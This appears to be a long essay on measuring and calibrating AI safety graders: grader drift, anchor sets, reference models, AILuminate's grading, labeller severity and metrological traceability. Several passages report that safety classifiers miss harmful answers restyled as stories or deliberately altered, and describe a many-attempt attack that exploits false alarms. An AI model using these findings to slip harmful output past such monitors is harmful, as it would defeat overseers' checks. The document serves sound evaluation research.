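The most direct test on harmful answers is small. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 to choose a grader for the safety-testing platform described in *MUSE* (2026). They gave both models the same prompt and the same 190 answers, taken from conversations in which an attacker sought harmful help. Each model sorted the answers into five levels, from direct refusal or no usable response up to full compliance, and the two chose the same level for 83.7% of them.

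GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of the answers as full compliance, and GPT-5.2 labelled only 4.7%. In a test that counts only full compliance as a failure, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 would raise the safety score from 87.9% to 95.3% with no change in the target models. All 14 disagreements about full compliance went the same way, which would happen about once in 8,000 times if each were equally likely to go either way. The newer safety grader was more lenient, which is further evidence against the belief that newer graders are stricter.

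GPT-5.2, the more lenient grader, was probably also more accurate here. In a separate check against human labels, it caught 94% of the answers that people had marked as full compliance, but people agreed with only 58% of its full-compliance labels. It still raised many false alarms, and GPT-4o probably raised even more because it flagged more answers. Both samples came from attack conversations, and Wang and colleagues deliberately over-represented full and partial compliance in the human-labeled sample, so neither shows how large the change would be in an ordinary safety test.

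GPT-4o flagged 23 answers, and GPT-5.2 flagged 9 of them. The disagreements all go one way, which is what a constant shift in the grader's scores would produce. A team that stores only pass-or-fail verdicts can't undo such a shift for individual answers, because GPT-4o's 23 identical verdicts don't show which 9 the newer grader would also flag. The team could still correct the overall rate if it knew each grader's sensitivity and specificity. To recalibrate individual answers, it would need scores on a scale from both versions.

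An older case involves Perspective, a commercial service that rates how toxic a text is. Researchers used it to compare language models, but its operators retrained it frequently. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that testing the same language models at different times led to different conclusions about them.

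A newer safety grader can also be more stable than older ones at one task and less stable at another. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested whether versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, changed their verdicts when retrieved documents were added to the text they classified. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on users' requests in 24% of cases, more than any earlier version tested, and Llama Guard 3 was the most stable. On models' answers, which safety scores depend on, Llama Guard 4 was the most stable and Llama Guard 3 the least.

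Other studies compare different safety graders instead of successive versions of the same grader, and find large disagreements. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven graders, including Llama Guard 3 and 4, judged the same answers. Their agreement was about 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Such disagreements can reverse a conclusion about whether a safety measure works. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports a test of a defence for the language model Dream. The defence cut the share of successful attacks from 51.7% to 42.7% when HarmBench's classifier graded the answers, but the share of harmful answers rose from 66.0% to 69.0% when another classifier, WildGuard, graded them. The rise is only nine answers out of about 300 per condition and could be chance, but WildGuard's grades still show no improvement.

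A new grader may apply a policy differently even if the policy text stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs. A team that rewrites the policy text to suit its new grader should first run that grader with the old text. Otherwise it can't tell how much of a change in the score came from the model and how much from the wording.

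Replacing a grader is also likely to affect some categories of harm more than others. The graders in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) largely agreed on answers about violence. In another category, Claude Haiku, unlike the other graders, marked most answers as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. Replacing one of the other graders with Haiku would barely change the violence score but would make the same target model look much worse in the other category. An average over all categories could hide most of that change.

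## Reference standards: fixed answers with trusted labels

An evaluation team needs a fixed set of answers to compare an old grader with a new one, and it needs the correct verdicts on those answers to find out which grader is right. Laboratories meet the same need with a reference standard, an object with an accepted value. If a balance shows 1.002 kg for a 1 kg reference weight, the technician knows that it reads 2 grams too high at that load.

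Standards form a hierarchy. A primary standard gets its value from a definition or an agreement, not from comparison with another standard. Until 2019, the primary standard of mass was a metal cylinder near Paris, which weighed one kilogram by definition. National laboratories calibrated their own standards against it or its copies, then used these to calibrate the working standards that technicians used every day. Each step adds some uncertainty but reduces wear on the better standard.

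Chemists often use a reference material, such as a batch of blood serum. An expert laboratory measures its cholesterol concentration with a slow, very accurate method, and hospitals then use the serum to check their faster analysers.

Safety evaluation has no equivalent of the cylinder, so the highest authority available is a group of experts who apply a written policy carefully to each answer. These experts are too slow to label thousands of answers, but a team could have them label a small set and use it to check ordinary human labellers. Those labellers could then label the larger set that the team uses to check its grader.

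### Anchor sets and reference models

An anchor set is a fixed collection of answers with trusted human labels. The team compares the grader's verdicts on these answers with the labels to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The answers are stored, so changes to the prompts or the target model can't affect the result.

To check the whole pipeline, the team retests a reference model, which is an AI model with fixed weights, in every round with the current prompts, harness and grader. If its score moves by more than the usual variation between runs, something other than the model has changed. Reference models and fixed answers with trusted labels are most informative when used together.

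| Grader's verdicts on the anchor set | Reference model's score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No detectable change |
| Same | Different | The prompts, harness or settings changed |
| Different | Different | The grader changed, perhaps along with something else |
| Different | Same | The grader changed on answers that the reference model seldom gives, or two changes cancelled out |

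A reference model has to stay fixed, so a team should store a copy of an open-weight model. A provider can withdraw a hosted model or change what its name points to, and a team that detects the change has still lost its reference. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that item response theory can reveal when a provider has changed the model behind a service. The method, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. The paper applies it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models.

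The reference model should also break the policy sometimes. If it never does, its answers can expose new false alarms, but they can't show that a grader has begun to miss violations.

### AILuminate's reference system

AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, uses reference models to set its grades. In version 1.0 (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025), the official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories. A combination of several AI graders labels each response as violating or not. MLCommons divides a system's violation rate by the reference system's and converts the ratio into a grade.

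| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

The reference comes from the two best-scoring "accessible" models, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons takes the worse of their two results, both overall and for each hazard, so the references for hate and privacy may come from different models.

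Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty. They designed the grader to miss as few violations as possible, so it raises many false alarms. They argue that the effect on grades is much smaller because the reference score has the same bias. This is only partly right, because taking the ratio of the two violation rates cancels the effect of missed violations but not of false alarms. A grader that misses a tenth of violations lowers both rates by a tenth, which leaves the ratio unchanged. False alarms add roughly the same amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

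Suppose the grader catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. The true rate of the reference system is 2%.

| | True rate | True ratio | Reported rate | Reported ratio | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.0% | 1.00 | 2.88% | 1.00 | – |
| System A | 0% | 0 | 1.00% | 0.35 | Excellent to Very Good |
| System B | 0.8% | 0.40 | 1.75% | 0.61 | Very Good to Good |
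| System C | 7.0% | 3.50 | 7.58% | 2.63 | Poor to Fair |

Subtracting the reference rate, as Google does when it reports changes from an earlier model, would remove the false-alarm floor, which is the violation rate that false alarms would give even a perfectly safe chatbot. If that floor is above 0.1%, such a chatbot can't be expected to earn a grade of Excellent. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system had received that grade on either AILuminate 1.0 or the jailbreak version. False alarms may be one reason.

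Chance errors in the reference score shift every system's grade in the same direction. If the reference system violates the policy on 10 of 1,000 prompts in a category, another sample of prompts could easily give 7 or 13. If the reference system had 7 violations and an equally safe chatbot had 13, the chatbot would have a ratio of 1.9 and a grade of Fair. The overall grade is steadier because it uses all 12,000 prompts, though Ghosh and colleagues caution that a result's error band can still span several grades.

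MLCommons expects its reference system to improve as better accessible models appear, whereas a laboratory's reference weight is meant to stay the same. If the reference system's violation rate falls from 2% to 1%, a chatbot whose own rate stays at 2% drops from Good to Fair. This suits buyers who want to compare a product with the current state of the art. To tell whether chatbots have become safer, readers need the violation rates themselves, and MLCommons needs to run the old reference models on the new version of the benchmark.

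MLCommons makes a change of reference visible by tying every official AILuminate score to a specific release of the benchmark (*What is the AILuminate benchmark?*). Publishers must also label results from deprecated versions as obsolete.

### Choosing answers for an anchor set

The size of an anchor set depends on the smallest error the team needs to detect. A grader that raises no false alarms on 300 acceptable answers could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 1%, at 95% confidence. A 1% false-alarm rate would turn a true violation rate of 1% into a reported rate of about 2%.

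It takes about 800 acceptable answers to estimate a specificity of 0.98 with a standard error of half a percentage point, and 100 violating answers to estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 with a standard error of three points. A random sample of 900 answers from a model with a 5% violation rate would contain only about 45 violations, so the team has to add more violating answers deliberately. Zhang and Yang's compatibility audit needs far fewer items because it is designed to detect large failures.

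Comparing two graders is easier than measuring one, because both grade the same answers. If a new grader flags 12 acceptable answers that the old one passed, and passes none that the old one flagged, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Covering many hazards and languages multiplies the number of labels needed. Twelve hazard categories in two languages make 24 combinations. With 100 violating and 300 acceptable answers for each, the set would contain 9,600 answers, and three labels per answer would require 28,800 human judgements. A smaller set could measure the overall error rates precisely and include just enough answers in each category to catch large shifts.

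Careful selection can reduce the number of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items could stand in for each of several safety benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the cost. But their method chooses items that distinguish between target models, and an anchor set needs answers that tell good graders from bad ones. Ten answers would also leave most kinds of harm unchecked.

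Anchor answers in languages other than English need input from people who know the local culture, because translated English answers are a poor test of whether a grader understands local insults or laws. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate's main suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture for their Hindi prompts. MLCommons therefore commissioned the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech, which worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes.

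People disagree about borderline answers, so designers may want to leave them out. MLCommons (2026) argues that these cases often test the most important boundaries, yet benchmarks usually either include them with unreliable scores or quietly drop them. It plans to send them to qualified human reviewers and to track "ground truth density", a measure of how much of its prompt set qualified people have validated.

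Dropping hard cases makes any grader look more accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety graders with human labels. Average accuracy rose from under 60% to 70% when the comparison kept only the 41 requests whose answers the graders judged most reliably. An anchor set should therefore mark which answers are borderline, so that the team can report errors on clear and borderline answers separately.

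Secrecy matters because a grader trained on the labels can reproduce them without applying the policy well. AILuminate's official prompts, its grader and the grader's training data are all private. MLCommons hides the grader partly because developers could otherwise use it as a filter in front of their chatbots and get a perfect score without perfect safety. Gray Swan, a testing company, also keeps its benchmark items private, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

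Outsiders can't check the labels if the anchor set is secret. AILuminate partly solves this problem with a second set of 12,000 practice prompts from the same pool, a tenth of which anyone can download. An evaluator could similarly publish part of its anchor set. A team that rents its grader sends the anchor answers to the provider at every check, so it needs an agreement that the provider won't train on them.

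MLCommons holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official test. A team can likewise keep some labelled answers that no grader has seen. If a grader does much better on the familiar answers than on similar reserve answers, leakage is a likely cause.

### Disagreement among human labellers

Label errors limit what an anchor set can show about a grader. Suppose 2% of the answers labeled "acceptable" actually break the policy. A perfect grader would flag them and appear to have a specificity of 0.98, so evaluators can't use the set to confirm that a grader has reached 0.995. In the earlier example, raising specificity from 0.98 to 0.995 lowered the reported violation rate from 6.4% to 5.0%.

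Collecting several labels per answer helps, but it helps less when the labellers make the same mistakes, as is also true of panels of AI graders. MLCommons used the majority of three labels for each response in the training data for AILuminate's grader. Ghosh and colleagues list clearer guidelines and more labels per response among the improvements they need.

Labellers also differ in how strict they are. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, estimate each rater's severity, the tendency to give lower scores than others for the same material. They also estimate centrality, the tendency to stay in the middle of the scale. Their method is a many-facet Rasch model, a form of item response theory with terms for the raters:

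log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives score k instead of the score just below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the output, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ the rater's severity, and τₖ the rater's threshold between the two scores.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including human writers and several AI models, on four seven-point scales. Pairs of raters who scored the same summary agreed only moderately, at 0.31 to 0.50, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Three raters were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe.

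Correcting for these habits changed the ranking. In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the AI models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Severe raters had scored one of those two models.

The evidence that raters differ is stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each source separately because they couldn't estimate a joint version, which makes comparisons between sources less secure. They describe the study as a proof of concept. The study is also about summary quality, and labellers may differ more or less when they judge safety.

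A labeller's severity could matter a great deal for borderline safety labels. If an average labeller is equally likely to call an answer violating or acceptable, then in a Rasch model with only these two labels, a labeller one unit stricter would flag it 73% of the time and a labeller one unit more lenient 27%. By majority vote, a panel of three of the stricter labellers would label the answer violating 82% of the time, and a panel of three of the more lenient ones 18%.

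If stricter people label a new batch of anchor answers, an unchanged grader will appear to have drifted because it will seem to miss more violations. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the groups of raters need to score some of the same items to distinguish strict raters from poor outputs. They suggest three to five ratings per output. A team can create the overlap by mixing some old answers into each new batch.

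A severity correction moves labels towards the average labeller's standard, but the average labeller may misread the policy or lack the necessary knowledge. MLCommons asked a mental-health group at Stanford to label responses about self-harm because ordinary labellers may miss unacceptable ones.

When experts disagree about an answer, the policy probably doesn't settle the case. A team should keep every vote and calculate the grader's error rates twice, counting the disputed answers first as violations and then as acceptable. If the specificity is 0.97 one way and 0.99 the other, that range is part of the standard's uncertainty.

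Agreement among AI graders can't replace human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports several requests where the four graders were almost unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

### Commutability

A reference material is useful only if instruments respond to it as they do to real samples, which chemists call commutability. Freeze-dried serum keeps for a long time, but the processing can make an analyser read it too high even though the analyser reads fresh blood correctly. A hospital that adjusted the analyser to read the serum correctly would make its patients' results less accurate.

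Laboratories test whether a reference material is commutable by measuring it and a range of patient samples with two methods. If the methods differ by 3% on the patient samples but by 10% on the reference material, the material isn't commutable for those methods. An anchor set passes the same test if two graders differ on it in the same way as they do on the evaluated model's answers.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of one way this can fail. They took 100 human-labelled answers, half of them violating, from a public dataset for comparing safety graders. A language model then rewrote the answers in three styles (bullet points, formal news and stories) while preserving their meaning. People who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels gave the same label at least 99% of the time. Four graders judged every version. The table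 compares their judgements of the original answers and the stories.

| Grader | Violations missed (of 50) | Acceptable answers flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 |

A change in style alone raised the share of violations that the HarmBench classifier missed from 0.12 to 0.36. If a target model broke the policy in 20% of its answers, the classifier would report a violation rate of 35% for the original style and 24% for stories. Bullet points slightly improved every grader's accuracy.

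The original answers were not commutable with the stories. The HarmBench classifier missed 4 more violations than Llama Guard 3 on the originals and 17 more on the stories. A conversion between the two graders based on the originals would therefore give wrong results for a model with a more literary style. Each figure in the table is based on only 50 answers, so the smaller shifts could be chance, but a rise from 6 to 18 is hard to explain by chance.

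Deliberate manipulation had larger effects. When Eiras and colleagues altered answers to mislead the graders but left the harmful content in place, WildGuard missed all 50 violating answers. It had previously caught 49 of them. An anchor set of ordinary answers would not reveal this weakness.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests graders against 6,642 human labels of model outputs. The researchers sent HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, both directly and with four attack methods. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

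The graders' accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. For direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% of those from Gemma 27B. Moving the threshold between "safe" and "harmful" didn't solve the problem, because the graders' scores barely separated harmful answers from safe ones.

The coin-toss result applies to a difficult selection of answers. People labelled only the outputs that another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged. This screening removed nearly all the plain refusals, which graders usually get right. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, and a grader correctly passes the 9,000 that are refusals. If it gets only 55% of the other 1,000 right, its overall accuracy is still 95.5%. The study therefore doesn't give the graders' sensitivity or specificity in an ordinary safety test.

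The human labels have limits too. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and, in 95% of cases, agreed on whether the answer was harmful. They counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the information was wrong. The graders' developers worked from different policies, so some of the graders' apparent errors may come from different definitions of harm.

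For tests of attacks, however, the flagged answers are the ones that matter. The paper reports that 1,437 of the answers StrongREJECT flagged were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, but it appears to have swapped the percentages. If the counts are right, only 22% of the flagged answers were harmful.

A grader whose specificity is excellent for a one-answer test can be useless for a test with thousands of attempts. One of the attacks tries each request up to 10,000 times and counts as successful if the grader flags any answer. If the grader's false-alarm rate is 0.1% per answer, 1,000 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

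This also affects AILuminate's jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much a system's safety declines under attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* explains that the same version of the grader judges answers given with and without attacks, to isolate the attacks' effect. That is better than using two graders, but it isolates the effect only if the grader makes the same errors on both sets of answers.

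### Last year's validation and this year's answers

A grader's error rates depend on the answers it grades, so the sensitivity and specificity a team measured last year may be wrong for a new target model, even if the grader's weights, instructions and policy haven't changed. Perfect results on last year's anchor set show that the grader is stable, but it may still misgrade the new model's answers.

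The two robustness studies don't show how large this error usually is. Their main results come from classifiers released in 2024, and newer language models may handle unfamiliar styles better. But a team can't assume that its own grader does, so it needs to label a fresh sample of answers from each new target model.

The sample should include answers that the grader passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose the grader flags 80 of 10,000 new answers, and people find that 50 of those break the policy. They also check 500 of the 9,920 answers that the grader passed and find one violation. At that rate, the grader missed about 20 violations in total, which suggests a true rate of 0.7% instead of the reported 0.8%. But one violation in 500 is consistent with anywhere from almost none to about 110 missed violations. When a grader flags few answers, measuring missed violations takes far more labelling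 than measuring false alarms.

### How an anchor set ages

A policy change can make the labels wrong. If a new policy permits information about drug dosages, a grader that follows it will seem to miss violations when scored against the old labels. The team can relabel the affected answers and keep both sets of labels, each marked with its policy version.

Leakage can make a grader look better than it is. Three of the four graders in *Know Thy Judge* came out after the public dataset that supplied the test answers, and Eiras and colleagues caution that several may have been trained on it or on very similar data. The HarmBench classifier, which came out before the dataset, was less accurate on it than Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Leakage could explain part of the difference, but so could better training.

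An anchor set also becomes saturated when every good grader gets nearly all of it right. It can no longer show which of two good graders is better, but it will still show if a new version of a grader is worse than the old one.

Benchmark prompts age in similar ways. MLCommons reports that BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmark quality, gave 26 AI benchmarks a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity. AILuminate scored 75, but MLCommons still expects it to degrade and plans to replace prompts when measurements show they no longer distinguish well between systems.

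If a team replaced every anchor answer in this way, it would lose the fixed set that comparisons over time depend on. The team can instead keep a core set of answers unchanged, add new ones, and report the core set's results separately.

The old answers can still be used to detect drift even if some of their labels are out of date, because detecting drift doesn't require correct labels. For example, a grader might flag 212 of 1,000 stored answers in January and 260 of the same answers in June, with the same instructions. If repeat runs normally differ by only a few answers, the grader has changed. New answers can't be used to detect this change once the January grader is gone, because nobody has its verdicts on them.

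## Traceability: the documented chain from a score to a reference

An anchor set can show how far a grader departs from human labels. Readers of a published score also need to know that the team checked the same grader that produced the score, and that the labels followed the policy. Metrologists call this kind of connection between a result and its reference traceability. JCGM's vocabulary entry *metrological traceability* requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" that accounts for the uncertainty each calibration adds.

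Suppose a shop scale shows 1.000 kg for a bag of apples. An inspector checked the scale against a brass weight last year. A regional laboratory had checked the brass weight against a better one, and the national metrology institute had checked that one against the country's standard of mass. Each check has a certificate that gives the date, the error found and the uncertainty, so the shopkeeper can relate the reading to the definition of the kilogram. If the certificate for the brass weight goes missing, the scale may still be accurate, but nobody can show that it is.

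*Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) gives very small weights as an example of a long chain. Before the kilogram was redefined, laboratories needed many successive comparisons to get from a 1 kg standard to a much lighter one, and each comparison added uncertainty.

### What a claim of traceability covers

Only results can be traceable, not instruments, laboratories or organisations, as Possolo and colleagues stress. A laboratory that owns a NIST-calibrated instrument still has to document what it measured, how it measured it and how uncertain the result is before that result can be traceable. Similarly, saying "we use a validated grader" doesn't show that a particular score is traceable, because the team may have validated the grader on English chat answers last spring and then used it on Hindi ones.

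A version log doesn't make a score traceable. It may record the grader's snapshot, the policy version and the harness release, which helps another team repeat the test, but it doesn't show how often the grader is wrong. Similarly, NIST's test report numbers identify documents, but Possolo and colleagues warn against accepting them as the sole proof of traceability.

The distinction matters because official advice on AI testing uses similar words for both ideas. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends labelling test versions so that evaluators can trace each result to the exact version that produced it. JCGM calls this kind of history "document traceability" and distinguishes it from the metrological kind. NAAIMES also recommends validating automated graders against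 human judgements on a representative sample, which is closer to a calibration. That validation can be a link in the chain only if the evaluator states the grader's error rates and their uncertainty.

A traceable result may still not be good enough for its purpose. For example, a safety score with a well-documented uncertainty of three percentage points can be traceable but useless for comparing two models that are one point apart.

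### The chain for a safety score

The chain for a safety score runs from the published rate to the policy text. One link is the labelling guide, which turns the policy into instructions and examples for the people who label answers.

| Link | What must be known | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate to grader snapshot | The exact release, instructions and settings that produced the verdicts | A model name that moves to a newer release |
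| Grader snapshot to anchor set | The grader's error rates on the set, and the date of the check | A provider that retires the grader before anyone checks it |
| Anchor set to human labels | Every vote, and how the team settled disagreements | A file that holds only the final labels |
| Human labels to labelling guide | The edition the labellers used, and how often they misapplied it | An edit to the guide halfway through the labelling |
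| Labelling guide to policy text | The policy version, and how the guide interprets it | A private or undated policy |

Checking the grader against the anchor set is a calibration in the full sense. Possolo and colleagues describe calibration as establishing how an instrument's readings relate to the values of a standard, and then using that relation to turn a reading into a result. In the earlier example, grader A reported a violation rate of 6.4%. Suppose it flags 16 of the 800 anchor answers labelled acceptable and 90 of the 100 labelled violating. Its specificity is then 0.98 and its sensitivity 0.90, and the team can correct the reading:

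corrected rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.064 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 5.0%

The correction is accurate only if the labels are. Suppose experts recheck all 900 labels and find that 8 of the 16 apparent false alarms really do break the policy, with no other errors. The grader now has 8 false alarms on 792 acceptable answers and catches 98 of 108 violating ones, so the corrected rate rises to 6.0%. A team that skipped the expert check would publish a figure one percentage point too low, even if it had logged its versions carefully.

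Writing a labelling guide from a policy requires interpretation, so the uncertainty of this step is harder to express as a number. A team could roughly estimate it by having two people independently write guides from the same policy, then having the same labellers apply both guides to the same answers.

Some labels deserve more trust than others, and chemists have a way to record this. To identify the plant in a ginkgo reference material, NIST used DNA evidence and graded its confidence on a four-level scale. Possolo and colleagues report that NIST certifies an identity only at the highest level. The makers of an anchor set could similarly certify the labels their experts are most confident in and mark the rest as uncertified.

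A model name that the provider can point to a new release breaks the chain, because the grader's error rates may have been measured on a different release from the one that graded the answers. If no fixed snapshot is available, the team can run the anchor set alongside the evaluation and record both dates. This is weaker evidence than a fixed snapshot, since the provider could still switch models between the two runs.

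Retiring a grader does less damage to old scores. If the team calibrated the grader and kept the evidence, scores from that time remain traceable, just as an old weighing remains valid after the shop scraps the scale. But the team can no longer fill gaps in the evidence, such as a missing measurement of the grader's specificity on Hindi answers.

Missing human votes break the chain even if every final label is correct. Without them, the team can't tell unanimous labels from two-to-one decisions or check whether unusually strict people labelled one category, so it can't state how uncertain its standard is.

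Outsiders can't verify the chain when the policy is private. According to Possolo and colleagues, the provider of a result has to support a claim of traceability, and the user has to judge it. OpenAI may have a complete chain for not_unsafe, but readers of the GPT-5 card can't judge it because they don't know the grader model or the policy version. An independent auditor could inspect the private documents and report on the chain without publishing them.

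The chain also branches, because the score depends on more than the grader. JCGM recommends that the effort spent on tracing each input be proportional to its effect on the result. In the DataRobot example, the rule for handling blocked items changed the score by almost four percentage points, so a team would need to document it as carefully as a calibration.

### The objection that harm has no unit

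A critic could accept the value of all this record-keeping and still deny that it amounts to metrology. The argument has five steps:

1. A traceable result needs a reference with an accepted value, and that reference is ultimately a unit, such as the kilogram.
2. Harm has no unit.
3. A community could agree on a substitute for a unit, but people's values differ, so they will not agree on which answers are harmful.
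4. Models and the ways people use them keep changing, so even an agreed definition would soon apply to something different.
5. Safety scores therefore can't be traceable, and the vocabulary of metrology gives them an authority they haven't earned.

Some evidence supports the claims about values and change. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that many of the harms in question exist only in relation to competing values and interests. Only 38% of the benchmarks it reviews explicitly base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) points out that measurement traditionally assumes a fairly stable property, whereas an AI system can keep changing through learning and fine-tuning.

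### Quantities defined by a procedure

JCGM accepts a measurement procedure or a measurement standard as a reference, as well as a unit, so the argument's first step, that a reference must be a unit, is wrong. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022), a guide for laboratory medicine, lists both the certified value of a reference material and the definition of a unit as possible references.

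Hardness is a quantity of this kind. In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into steel with a fixed force, and the depth of the dent determines the hardness number. A different tip or force would give a different number. A steel mill and its customer can still compare results because they follow the same procedure and check their machines on the same kind of reference blocks.

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by their resistance to scratching. A geologist tests a specimen against ten reference minerals, from talc to diamond, to see which it scratches and which scratch it. Possolo and colleagues accept that such results can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises, although not to the International System of Units.

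Some clinical tests also depend on an agreed procedure. The measured activity of a liver enzyme varies with the temperature and chemicals in the test, so laboratories have to agree on these conditions before they can compare results.

Blood-cell counts are even more like safety scores, because a violation rate is also a count. A technician may count 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells. Possolo and colleagues explain that the count requires a standard for what a neutrophil is, which could be a varied collection of images with descriptions of the identifying features. For a violation rate, a labelling guide with example answers can serve as the standard.

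This reply solves the problem of units and reduces the problem of values. People who disagree about whether drug dosage information is harmful can still agree that an answer breaks a written policy against it, as long as they accept a common procedure. Changes in the model aren't an obstacle either, because each score can be dated, just as a laboratory dates the results of blood tests that vary from week to week.

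However, the reply supports only a narrow claim. A traceable score could establish how often a model's answers to a certain population of prompts break version 4 of a policy, but not how much harm the model causes. To measure harm, evaluators would need evidence that links scores to outcomes in real use, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* finds that this calibration is missing.

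A poor procedure can also produce traceable results. Suppose an evaluator defines the measurand as the share of answers that HarmBench's classifier flags. Other teams could download the classifier and reproduce the score, and the classifier could never be wrong, because its output would define what counts as a violation. But in the test by Eiras and colleagues, it missed 18 of 50 violating answers written as stories, and this definition would count all 18 as safe. Human labelling under a written guide is a better reference, and it can stay in use when any particular grader is replaced. However, it adds uncertainty, because people apply a guide less uniformly than a hardness tester presses a cone into steel.

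The type of scale matters too. Topaz is 8 on the Mohs scale and fluorite is 4, but topaz isn't twice as hard, because the numbers give only an order. A grader's safety scores from 0 to 10 may also give only an order, in which case their average has no clear meaning. A pass or fail rate avoids this problem.

Unlike hardness testers, safety evaluators rarely share a procedure. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks and concludes that many apparent comparisons are between incompatible measurements. A developer can help readers follow its models over time by making its scores traceable to its own policy. But to compare two developers, readers need scores from a procedure both used.

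### Psychological testing as an alternative model

Perrier argues that different parts of an AI system call for different kinds of measurement. Metrology suits the hardware, where engineers can measure voltage and energy use in standard units. Behaviour such as scheming may have more in common with psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. Psychologists can't observe intelligence or extraversion directly, so they infer these traits from a person's responses to many test items.

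On this view, a raw benchmark score is an instrument's reading, and the result is the trait that a statistical model infers from it. Psychologists also use different evidence to judge a test. They check whether its items measure the same trait, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether its scores predict behaviour elsewhere. They often define the scale by a reference population, as when an IQ of 100 represents the average of a sample. AILuminate's grades are more like IQ scores than weights in kilograms, because they compare each chatbot with reference models that MLCommons expects to replace.

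Which approach is better depends on the claim. A chain back to the policy can support "3% of the answers to these prompts broke the policy", because people can count those answers. "This model is honest" describes a trait, which even a perfectly calibrated grader can't establish if the prompts give the model few opportunities to lie.

Perrier recommends combining the two approaches, in a short outline of a research programme that reports no experiments. Combining them makes sense because a psychometric model of safety would usually take a grader's verdicts as its data, so the grader would still need to be calibrated. If the grader becomes stricter, the model's estimates will change as if the AI systems had become less safe or the test items had become harder.

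### What official bodies have said

By late 2026, official work on AI metrology had identified open questions and produced guidance and plans, but apparently no recognised reference for safety scores. Evaluators in different organisations had no official anchor set, labelling procedure or reference model to calibrate against.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considers many of the basic problems unsolved. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, says that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured. Its open questions include how to validate language-model graders, how to quantify uncertainty, and how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft guide until March 2026, says that consistent practices "are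 only beginning to emerge". The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that AI scientists published in 2025, also lists better metrology among its priorities, to make measurements of risk precise and repeatable.

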